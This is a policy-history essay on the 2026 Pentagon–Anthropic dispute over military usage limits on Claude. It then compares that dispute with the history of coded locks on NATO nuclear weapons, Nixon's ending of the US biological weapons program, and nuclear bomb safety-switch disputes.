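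The positions roughly match the officials' jobs. Lutnick's department promotes American industry, while Michael had negotiated the failed contract and written the case against the company. Bessent's position is harder to explain by his job alone. He cut off Anthropic in March, but by spring he was worried about what Mythos could do to banks. His department's interest in Anthropic grew only when the company had something that affected banks.

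### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that people who answer to voters should make military decisions. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to fight, within laws that Congress writes, and Congress or the courts can hold them to account, whereas Amodei was not elected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If every supplier added its own prohibitions, commanders would have to remember which model allowed which mission.

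There is also a practical argument for the Pentagon's position. Michael told the court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. No commander would want to do that under fire. The Pentagon also cannot tell from a contract how a model trained to follow a company's principles will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court.

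Anthropic's argument rests on its knowledge of its own product. The company tests Claude and believes that it is not yet reliable enough to kill without a person involved. On this view, a manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some use should say so, even to a customer with the legal right to use it that way. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

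Anthropic also argues that "lawful" is a weak limit. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are mostly department policy, which the department can rewrite. Surveillance law assumes that someone must read what the government collects, but an AI system can combine millions of scattered, lawfully obtained records into a profile of one person. A promise to stay within the law therefore allows many uses that Congress has never considered.

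Each argument has a weak point. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept its promises, so the two bans would have protected people only as far as officials honored them. A company that wins two restrictions could also ask for more later, and the public would have no vote on them. The government never needed the supply-chain label to keep control of the military. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. They disagree about whether the government may also drive such a company out of other firms' defense work.

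### Why the Pentagon did more than cancel a contract

Agency interest explains the Pentagon's demand fairly well. Hegseth judged the AI office by how fast it spread AI through the department, and usage restrictions slow that down. Agency interest explains the punishment less well, because an office that wanted fast adoption had good reason to keep Claude. Combatant commands that relied on the model had even more reason to, but if any objected, they did so privately.

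Officially, the Pentagon acted out of concern for security. That concern had some basis, because the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude and could not fully predict its behavior. But the timing does not suggest fear of sabotage. On February 24 Hegseth said nothing about the models being unsafe, and he considered forcing Anthropic to supply more of them. The risk memorandum came three days after the announcement it was supposed to justify. In a sworn statement on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden faults.

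Dependence on one supplier is a more believable worry, and Michael has admitted to it. The usual remedy is to buy from several companies, which the Pentagon later did, and that would have worked without calling Anthropic a threat.

Presidential politics best explains the scale of the response. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and his order covered agencies that have nothing to do with war. Amodei told his staff that the government disfavored the company partly because it had not supported Trump. Yet the Pentagon's demands began months before Trump's post. By April his aides were discussing cooperation on Mythos, so any political grudge quickly gave way to interest in a useful product.

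The judges' backgrounds only partly fit a partisan reading of the rulings. Lin, a Biden appointee, ruled for Anthropic, and two Trump appointees formed the majority against it. But a Republican president appointed Henderson, who dissented, and all three appeals judges had agreed in April to leave the designation in place. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) contrasted that panel's sympathetic tone with Lin's criticism of the Pentagon.

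Hegseth's announcement showed personal anger, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". The emails between Michael and Amodei showed much less of it; they stayed polite, and the two men were still working on drafts after the ban. If dislike drove the outcome, it probably came from someone above Michael.

Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supports her view. But the order of events partly supports Katsas. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, so a company that signed quietly would presumably have avoided what he threatened. The government weakened that argument, however, by telling Lin's court that its worry about Anthropic altering its models would have remained "regardless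 of DoW's contractual rights".

No single motive explains every step. The Pentagon had an ordinary interest in fewer restrictions and a reasonable worry about dependence, which were reason enough to end the contract. Trump and Hegseth imposed the ban covering all agencies and the order to contractors, neither of which would have made a military network safer.

### What the other companies accepted

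Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Most of the evidence supports him. The eight companies with classified-network agreements accepted "lawful operational use". The full contracts are not public, so some may contain narrower limits.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and both said the deal included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this to his staff as "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor at a difficult moment for Anthropic. If the layer can block requests, OpenAI kept more technical control over military users than Anthropic ever had, because Claude Gov's safeguard could not block anything. The Pentagon would then have rejected Anthropic's written restriction but accepted a working one from OpenAI, which, unlike Anthropic, had agreed to the Pentagon's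 wording.

Rival software companies had lobbied together in the encryption fight, but Anthropic's exclusion created sales for its competitors. Some of the competitors' employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities. Trade associations, former service secretaries and retired officers also backed Anthropic, but the designation remained in place.

To end the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic, staff spent about six months moving classified work to other models, and Maven's users had to manage without Claude. Once substitutes existed, Anthropic's bargaining power was roughly limited to this disruption. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

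Other suppliers now have to weigh that risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their position. A company that doubts its model is safe for some military task could still raise the problem privately, or build a limit into the model and describe it as technical. Either option is now less risky than writing the limit into a contract, which officials, courts and the public might read.

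## Outside coalitions: nuclear weapon locks and the end of the US biological weapons program

The Pentagon cut off Anthropic even though the company had the support of retired officers, trade associations and some of its competitors' employees. Outsiders had more success in two earlier disputes about weapons. In the 1960s a congressional committee, a few engineers and President Kennedy put coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, and many officers resented the locks. In 1969 President Nixon ended the offensive biological weapons program against the wishes of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers.

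### Who really held the bombs

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with the forces of several NATO allies. American law barred it from giving the allies possession, so Americans formally kept custody until a war began. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised nuclear matters for Congress, doubted that this custody was real. In late 1960 some of its members inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries.

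On some runways they found allied aircraft ready to take off with American bombs attached and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had come as a scientific adviser, asked one sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to leave. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

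Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, later called the arrangement "just a token custody" in a closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He feared that rebel officers might seize the weapons, or that saboteurs might reach them in a country with an unstable government.

Agnew already knew of a device that might help. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) traces it to Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Wilkes had been working on preventing accidents, not on allies' access to the weapons. Sandia was fitting many warheads with sensors that kept them from arming until they detected something unique to real use, such as the acceleration of a missile. A demolition charge sits still, so such a sensor would have nothing to detect. Wilkes's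 switch instead closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses, which a soldier would have to send on purpose.

Two of Wilkes's colleagues briefed Agnew on this work in 1960. After the trip, Agnew realized that the same switch could keep a bomb useless until someone in authority sent the code. Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, so his account may be generous to its engineers. He did not work on the locks himself and relied on documents and colleagues' memories.

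### Kennedy changes the default

The committee reported to the new President, John F. Kennedy, in early 1961 and recommended electronic devices. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, then stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way.

The freeze gave supporters of locks leverage. Before it, disagreement about locks would have let more unlocked weapons go to Europe. During it, disagreement meant the allies got no new weapons, an outcome nobody at NATO headquarters wanted. In the invented negotiation over the armed drone, the default rule likewise determined which side could wait without losing out.

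The Pentagon ran three secret studies of the problem in 1961, and some of them concluded that better guards would be enough. The services also objected to the name "prescribed action link" and insisted on "permissive action link", which sounded less like an order. Two Sandia engineers, Don Cotter and Leon Smith, showed the hardware to civilian and military offices across Washington. The lock's control unit and batteries weighed about 25 pounds, and the engineers carried them on commercial flights as hand luggage. Officials could still oppose the lock, but the demonstrations made it hard to claim that nobody knew how to build one.

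By May 1, 1962, Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces, and officials briefed senior committee members on it, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). Four weeks later his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options for the locks in a memorandum, which appears with Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

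| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Finished by | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $3 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15 million |
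| 5 | Option 4, plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23 million |

On June 6 Kennedy chose the fifth option. He told the Defense Secretary to bring him an installation schedule for approval, which gave him a way to follow up. The money went into the budget of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, so no service had to give up an aircraft to pay for locks.

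Kennedy's choice went further than the committee wanted. Holifield complained that locks on weapons aboard American ships might delay their use and served no purpose, since no ally could reach them. Without Kennedy, Congress would probably have settled for something like the second or third option.

Without the committee, Kennedy would have depended on the Pentagon for information about the runways. He might have acted anyway after the Cuban missile crisis that October. The Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks then, and American officers there had orders to destroy them rather than let anyone fire them without Kennedy's permission. Wilkes's switch probably saved the most time. Even with a working device, Wiesner expected the smallest option to take a year.

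### What the commanders feared

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee in September 1962 that the locks could serve a purpose "in certain areas", meaning on weapons that foreigners might get hold of. He opposed rushing locks onto weapons held only by Americans, because a hurried device could leave the United States "disarmed in effect".

Part of this was a worry about reliability, which Wiesner had addressed in his May memorandum, telling Kennedy that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less reliable. Lemnitzer also worried about communications, because American troops would be left with weapons they couldn't use if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code. Holifield took this seriously because his inspectors had found a base that relied on local commercial telephone lines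 to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

Wiesner's memorandum had already pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, and the weapon would then be as ready to use as it had been without a lock. This flexibility met Lemnitzer's concern, but it also meant that the lock could protect against very different things. Wiesner listed four purposes:

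- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis;
- keeping a weapon useless to a group or country that had seized it by force.

Existing safeguards already partly served the first purpose, and no current device could fully achieve the last, because people with enough time might work around the lock. A code would serve the third purpose well if a distant headquarters held it, but it would not stop the officer beside the bomb if that officer carried it.

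General Maxwell Taylor, who advised Kennedy and soon succeeded Lemnitzer, listed where the code would be held among the facts planners needed to know. Kennedy's order did not specify this. The omission probably made the order easier for commanders to accept, and it left them room to weaken the locks later.

### Slow and uneven installation

The first kits reached Air Force missile units about seven months after the funding arrived. The batteries and chargers then had problems, and Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to fix them and calm some very resentful officers. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project top priority for resources, which suggests that a presidential order had not been enough to speed it up.

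Locks spread more slowly where the commanders' objections were strongest. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles, which were in silos in the United States, until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that once those missiles had a code, the Air Force kept it set to all zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy left most of its weapons at sea without locks, which was close to what Holifield had wanted.

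Even in Europe, installing the locks took more than a decade. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus, the Defense Secretary learned that many of the shorter-range weapons there still had no locks. Installing the remaining locks took about two more years, and in 1981 roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only a mechanical combination lock.

Some officers came to like the locks because the military could scatter weapons in a crisis, away from storage sites where an enemy might destroy them all at once, and still control who used them. The engineers had not made this case for the locks at first, though doing so might have shortened the dispute.

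### Six months to end a weapons program

The biological weapons program began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s the Army had built factories and stockpiles and run large field trials. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon closed the program just as 25 years of work had "finally reached fruition". Technical failure therefore cannot fully explain the closure.

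The biological weapons program's political trouble began with an accident involving nerve gas, a chemical weapon. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near an Army test site that had been spraying the gas. Most people did not distinguish between chemical and biological weapons, and neither did Representative Richard McCarthy, a New York Democrat who began questioning both programs in public.

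Melvin Laird, Nixon's Defense Secretary, had spent 16 years in Congress and recognized the danger to his budget. In the spring of 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a review of the whole subject. On May 28 Nixon ordered the review, one of dozens in his first year. An interagency group that included the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency worked on it until November.

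The format of the review mattered a great deal. Kissinger wanted reviews to give the President distinct options with the arguments for each, because he thought papers that every agency agreed on hid the real choices. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive biological capability, and the paper included their view as one option. If the procedure had required every agency's consent, their objection could have blocked any change. The National Security Council, which does not vote, met on November 18 to discuss the options, and Nixon decided alone.

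Laird did not support the Chiefs. He wanted to keep biological research for defense. He also considered chemical weapons useful and wanted to protect them by getting the public to see them as separate from biological weapons, which were eroding the goodwill in Congress that he needed for the war in Vietnam. His position is a problem for the idea that officials' views follow the interests of their office, unless a defense secretary's interest is the whole department's budget. In that case, giving up a small and unpopular program was sensible.

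### Scientists with a way in

Scientists had opposed the program for years without much effect. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had helped collect the signatures of more than 5,000 scientists on a petition to President Johnson. In 1969 he had a better route to the White House through Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) recounts that the two ran into each other at an airport while Kissinger was looking into biological weapons.

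Kissinger also had formal scientific advice. During the review, the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, recommended giving up offensive biological weapons. Meselson's argument appealed to people with no interest in disarmament. He reasoned that biological weapons added little to the power of the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, but could let a country too poor for nuclear weapons kill on a similar scale. The United States therefore had more to lose than anyone from showing that biological weapons worked.

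Almost nobody inside the military needed biological weapons enough to fight hard for them. Diseases take days to disable soldiers, and a change of wind could carry germs to friendly troops or civilians. No service had built its identity, promotions or main war plans around these weapons. Nixon thought nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack better than germs would. The workers at Fort Detrick, the program's main laboratory in Maryland, had more to lose, and the government later turned part of the site into a cancer research center.

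On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the stockpile destroyed. He could do it quickly because the weapons were under his authority and ending the program required no new money from Congress.

Without Laird's request, the question would probably have waited for Congress, which passed limits on open-air tests that same month. Those limits might have weakened the program without ending it. Nixon could still have reached the same decision on military grounds without the scientists, since the Chiefs' case was weak. But the scientists gave him an assessment from people who understood the weapons and whose jobs did not depend on them.

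The same review led to a very different policy on chemical weapons. Nixon promised never to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile for retaliation, as both Laird and the Chiefs wanted. He also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The procedure, the President and most of the advisers were the same, so the difference probably came from how much the military wanted each weapon.

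Nixon's decision to end the biological weapons program was harder to carry out than to make. Officials first had to settle whether toxins, the poisons that living things produce, counted as chemical or biological weapons. Nixon banned them too in February 1970. In 1975 Senate investigators discovered that a CIA laboratory had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin anyway. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. Nixon's decision eliminated the US weapons and made the treaty possible, but it did not produce the restraint abroad that its supporters hoped for.

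### What helped, and how much

A ready technical fix, a patron with formal power, a weak or divided sponsor, and a scheduled review seem to have helped in these cases, though each needs some adjustment to fit both cases.

In the biological weapons case, the military had a substitute rather than a technical fix, because nuclear weapons already provided deterrence. So it may be more accurate to ask whether the military can give up something dangerous and keep most of what it values. Wilkes's lock met that test for weapons in allied hands, but less well for weapons at sea.

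The review that led to the locks was not scheduled either. Committee members inspected the bases on their own initiative, and the freeze on shipments then forced a decision. A deadline may therefore work as well as a review, since both give officials a reason to decide now. Safety advocates usually have no such reason to offer, because the sponsor loses nothing by waiting.

| Case | Fix or substitute | Patron | Sponsor | Forced decision | Result |
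|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on weapons for allied forces | Working switch | Kennedy and the committee | Accepted the need | Freeze on shipments | Ordered in 1962, finished about 1976 |
| Locks on American weapons at sea | Working switch | Kennedy, with the committee opposed | Opposed | None | Mostly left out |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear deterrence | Nixon | Weak and divided | Policy review | Ended |
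| Lethal chemical weapons | Nuclear deterrence | None for abolition | United | The same review | Kept for retaliation |

The second and fourth rows are more useful, because successful campaigns always look well designed in hindsight. In both, a fix or substitute existed and the President was paying attention, but the military cared more and the outside coalition was split or missing. Four cases that are really two pairs cannot show which circumstance matters most.

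### A safety switch that the Air Force bypassed

A later dispute, over protecting a nuclear bomb against accidents, is a better test because the engineers again had the device ready and lost. In January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through all but one of the steps needed to explode. Sandia later developed a design with two independent safety devices, so that a fire or crash could set off the bomb only if both failed. One opened only on an electrical signal that stray current was very unlikely to imitate.

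The B61-5 bomb had this equipment. In the late 1970s the Air Force planned to arm F-4 fighters on NATO alert with the bomb, but the F-4 was too old to send the signal in flight. The loading crew would have to either send the signal on the ground or turn a bypass switch on the bomb's case that took the safety device out of the circuit.

Stevens, who was working on the problem at Sandia, proposed a compromise in which the crew would send the signal when it entered the lock code, which he understood would happen as late as possible. The bomb would then have both safety devices for most of its time on alert. The Air Force instead bypassed one of the devices when it loaded the bomb, so the planes stood on peacetime alert with that protection switched off.

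The refusal is surprising because Stevens's proposal seems to have required little. The Air Force may have wanted to spare its crews an extra step in the minutes before takeoff. It may also have thought that the coded lock already made the bomb safe enough. Sandia insisted on keeping locks and safety devices separate because they should open at different times. A lock should open soon after the order to use the weapon arrives, so that troops are ready, while a safety device should stay closed until the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target.

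Two of the four circumstances were present: a working fix and a regular safety review that included Sandia's experts. But the sponsor was united, and the aircraft were part of its central mission. The civilian weapons agency had a right to object to the safety rules, and Stevens used it to take the matter to more senior managers, though "perhaps not high enough", in his words. Nobody with Kennedy's power ever made the dispute a priority, and deployment of the bombs did not depend on resolving it.

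Voting made a review even less useful to the dissenters. In the early 1980s the Army wanted crews of its new Pershing II missile to rehearse the countdown until one second before launch, with the real warhead and motor igniters in place. The Army's argument was reasonable, since human errors during the countdown had caused many failures in exercises with the older Pershing. Stevens thought the idea absurd and wrote a statement recommending against it. The safety group rejected the statement by five votes to two, and it went into the record as a minority opinion. The two votes in favor came from the Energy Department, which had inherited the civilian side of the weapons program, and a Pentagon nuclear agency. The operational test office, by contrast, can report its own findings to Congress without winning a vote.

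Better protection for older weapons took even longer. A presidential task group found in 1985 that a program to improve the safety of the existing stockpile had taken more than five years to carry out. Stevens, who supplied the group with background papers, writes that the delay distressed its members. The group, which included Harold Agnew, suggested that the President issue a directive confirming that the Energy Department shared responsibility for the weapons' safety with the Pentagon.
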